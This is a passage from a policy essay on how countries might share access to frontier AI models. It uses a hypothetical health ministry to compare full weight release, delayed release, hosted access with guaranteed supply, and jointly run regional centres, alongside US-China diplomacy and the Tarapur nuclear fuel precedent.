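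The form of the benefit also affects competition between states. If profits are shared, a country loses less when another builds the strongest AI first, so it has less reason to compete. Sharing the technology can intensify the race, because a country that has nearly caught up may decide that competing is worthwhile.

### Whether "sharing" hides dependency

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing may reproduce dependency and that the word "benefits" hides how much of the profit was extracted from the recipients in the first place. Their example is genetic resources, which developing countries have supplied for research under international agreements, usually without getting the resulting pandemic products in return. They expect AI benefit-sharing to become a tool of rivalry between the United States and China, much like foreign aid. Both later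 helped write the Oxford framework, so they object to how governments would share, not to sharing itself.

Dennis and colleagues concede much of this. A supplier might break its promise after a country had planned around it, leaving that country worse off than if it had received no promise. A supplier might also forbid the recipient to build competing models, or require it to use only the supplier's cloud. They observe that a supplier seeking influence sees an advantage in the same dependence that a recipient seeking independence sees as a defect.

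A recipient could test each condition by asking whether the supplier would still want it if the recipient bought an equally safe model from someone else. A duty to report serious incidents passes because it reduces danger whoever made the model, while a duty to use one company's cloud fails. This test would make it harder to present a sales contract as a safety measure, though it would not remove dependency.

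### What each side needs

People who want wider access need it to last, and they need to be able to adapt the model, keep local data private and afford to run it. They also want a say in the rules, but the summer's meetings showed that some governments have more say than others. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the heads of leading AI companies joined the G7 leaders in Évian, while the UN brought its whole membership together in Geneva. Taking part in the Geneva meeting does not give a country a vote on what those companies release.

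People who worry about misuse and loss of control need dangerous capabilities to be withheld, and they need someone to be able to monitor use and stop it.

Lasting access, private data and the freedom to alter a model conflict directly with these aims. Lower prices and a say in the rules conflict with them much less, so governments could grant both without first settling the dispute over weights.

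### One health ministry under four arrangements

A health ministry with 400 clinics and 30 hospitals might already use a small downloaded model for translation, and it could keep that model under any of these arrangements. But it might also want a much stronger model to advise nurses in 20,000 consultations a day and to search its hospitals' software for flaws.

| Need | Full release | Release delayed until defences are ready | Hosted access with guaranteed supply | Weights at jointly run regional centres |
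|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access lasts | Yes | Yes, after the wait | While the guarantee holds | While members maintain the centre |
| Users can adapt the model | Freely | Freely, after the wait | Within the provider's limits | Under the centre's rules |
| Local data stays private | Yes, on local machines | Yes, after the wait | No, the provider receives it | It stays in the region |
| Affordable | Free weights, costly chips | The same, but later | Yes, for small and medium use | If members share the cost |
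| A say in the rules | No | Only if recipients help set the date | Only if the contract provides it | Yes, for members |
| Dangerous capabilities held back | No | Until release | Yes, if the filters work | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Someone can monitor use | No | Only before release | Yes | Yes, the centre can |
| Someone can stop use | No | Only before release | Yes, within hours | Yes, if the members' rules allow it |

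Under full release, the ministry downloads the weights on the first day. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 on sixteen rented chips costs about $420,000 a year. Patients' records stay in the country. A technician can immediately start using the model to look for flaws in the hospitals' software, but so can a ransomware gang.

A delayed release gives the technician a head start if the ministry gets hosted use of the model in the meantime. Suppose, as an invented example, that the hospitals repair a fifth of their remaining flaws each month. After six months, 26 per cent of the flaws are still open, and getting below 10 per cent takes more than ten months. If a rival publishes a comparable model after four months, 41 per cent are still open to attackers. The head start therefore lasts only until the first rival publishes, even if the hospitals need longer.

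Someone also has to decide when defences are ready. If the developer judges by hospitals in California, it releases the model while the ministry is still exposed, but waiting for the ministry's slowest hospital delays the release for everyone else. For biological threats, that delay could last many years.

With hosted access, the ministry pays about $263,000 a year at K3's launch price, less than the chips would cost. The provider can filter requests from the clinics while giving the hospitals' vetted technician fuller access. But either the provider or its government could end the service.

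A guarantee of supply would therefore have to include a substitute. For example, a second host in another country could hold a copy of the model and take over if the supplier withdrew for a reason the agreement did not permit. An international body could decide whether the reason was permitted, as the IAEA decides on claims to its fuel bank. Without a substitute, the ministry could win its case and still lack access to a model. The supplier's government would also have to sign the agreement, because American export law can apply to American technology held by a host abroad.

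At a regional centre, the ministry and its neighbours would hold the weights jointly. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the GovAI report, suggest that countries pool chips as they share physics equipment at CERN. The regional centre would share the model as well. If three ministries of the same size shared sixteen chips, and the chips could handle their combined use, each would pay about 140,000 dollars a year. The records would stay in the region, and the centre could close the account of a user who attacked somebody.

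This arrangement comes closest to meeting both sets of needs, but it also requires the most from everyone. A company would have to give its most valuable file, the model weights, to an institution it did not control. If six centres each had a 1 per cent chance of a leak every year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent in one year and 45 per cent over ten. The centres also add no safety when a model's weights are already public, because a user they turned away could download them.

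### Tarapur in 1978 and Fable in 2026

Hosted access and regional centres both depend on a supplier keeping its word, at least for newer models. The American government unilaterally changed the terms in 1978, when it made fuel for Tarapur conditional on wider inspections, and again in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign access to Claude Fable 5.

A company can therefore keep a promise of supply only while its government permits it, and a later law can override the government's own promise. On the day of the order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Even under such a process, the ministry could lose access to the model. Assurance of supply has to rest on something the user already holds or can get elsewhere, as India eventually got its fuel from France.

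The comparison is weak in several places. India had a thirty-year agreement between governments, while Fable was a new commercial service. Congress passed its law in public and allowed about two years before it applied to existing agreements, but Anthropic had to comply with the Fable order the same day. India could have restored its supply by opening more facilities to inspectors, but a hospital in Nairobi had no such option. Fable's users also had substitutes that evening, including Anthropic's older models, and got the model back in less than three weeks, whereas the Tarapur dispute was not settled until 1982. Tarapur is better evidence that a long-term promise can fail, and the Fable order is better evidence of how quickly a hosted service can stop.

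Five days after the order, Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop of experts. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, considers an American offer of "assured access" to leading models in exchange for safety and security commitments. It finds that many countries do not currently trust the United States as a long-term partner. Without trust, an assurance matters less than the leverage each side has over the other. American companies want India's data and Brazil's energy, but many poorer countries have no such leverage. Even countries that do may be able to use it only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere.

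The memo also reports that foreign reactions to the Fable order centred on the American "kill switch" rather than the model's capabilities. Many governments regard catastrophic AI risks as remote compared with jobs and dependence on foreign companies. A health ministry might therefore be polite but do little if asked to help prevent rogue AI, while an offer that began with protecting its hospitals from ransomware would address a danger it already knows.

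### When a rival offers weights without conditions

Suppose the ministry finds a supplier it trusts. It will still accept conditions only while

value of the conditional offer − cost of the conditions > value of the best unconditional model

Suppose a hosted model is worth 10 million dollars a year to the ministry, the conditions cost it 2 million in paperwork and lost independence, and the best free model is worth 7 million. The ministry accepts, because the hosted model is still worth 8 million after those costs. If a rival then publishes weights worth 9 million, the ministry does better by leaving, unless the supplier drops some conditions or improves its offer. These figures are invented, but in early December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed models in general ability, which leaves little room for expensive conditions.

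Keeping the ministry in the agreement would not solve the safety problem. A gang that never signed could still use the rival's weights, and monitoring 400 clinics would not reveal it.

The Stanford memo treats the size of this gap as a central uncertainty. If closed models pull far ahead, their suppliers can ask for a lot in return for access. If open models stay close, most countries can do without assured access except for a few demanding tasks. Hacking defence is probably one of these, since in that area open-weight models trail by six to seven months. Conditions attached to chips might last longer, but Chinese companies also sell chips, and competition could weaken them as it weakened conditions in the early nuclear trade.

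Competition also protects recipients. A supplier that demanded exclusive use of its cloud would lose customers to a rival's free model sooner than one that asked only for incident reports, so suppliers tend to drop the conditions that Wiaterek and Snoeij fear most.

### What Washington and Beijing could change

Only the United States and China could now stop most rivals from publishing weights without conditions. In September they set up a dialogue on AI, which was due to hold a round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also planned to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

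The November summit in Shenzhen gave little sign that the talks would lead to limits on releases. President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while President Xi called for safety coordination (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

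In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think the talks should avoid limits for now. They expect Beijing to see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, and they reject trading advanced chips for restraint on open weights. They want experts to compare tests and protections regularly, with each government acting for its own reasons. This is sensible advice for two governments that distrust each other. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent in space, where the United States shares tracking data with China to prevent satellite collisions.

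The problem of rival suppliers would remain unsolved at first, but common tests could narrow it. If American and Chinese testers measured hacking ability the same way, both governments might independently conclude that a model was too dangerous to publish. China's draft export catalogue would give Beijing a legal means to act on that conclusion, but Washington has no equivalent for published weights. In November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, after which no one can withhold the weights.

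The talks will need officials who can evaluate models and set thresholds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to do this, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". The two governments' channel for reporting incidents is still worth having because it could help them warn hospitals about a dangerous model after its release.

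The health ministry is not a party to these talks. If the two governments ever agreed to hold back the strongest weights, the ministry would lose the free alternative that gives it bargaining power with both of them. Countries in this position would do best to ask that the same agreement guarantee their supply from the day the limits take effect, because they would have much less to bargain with afterwards.
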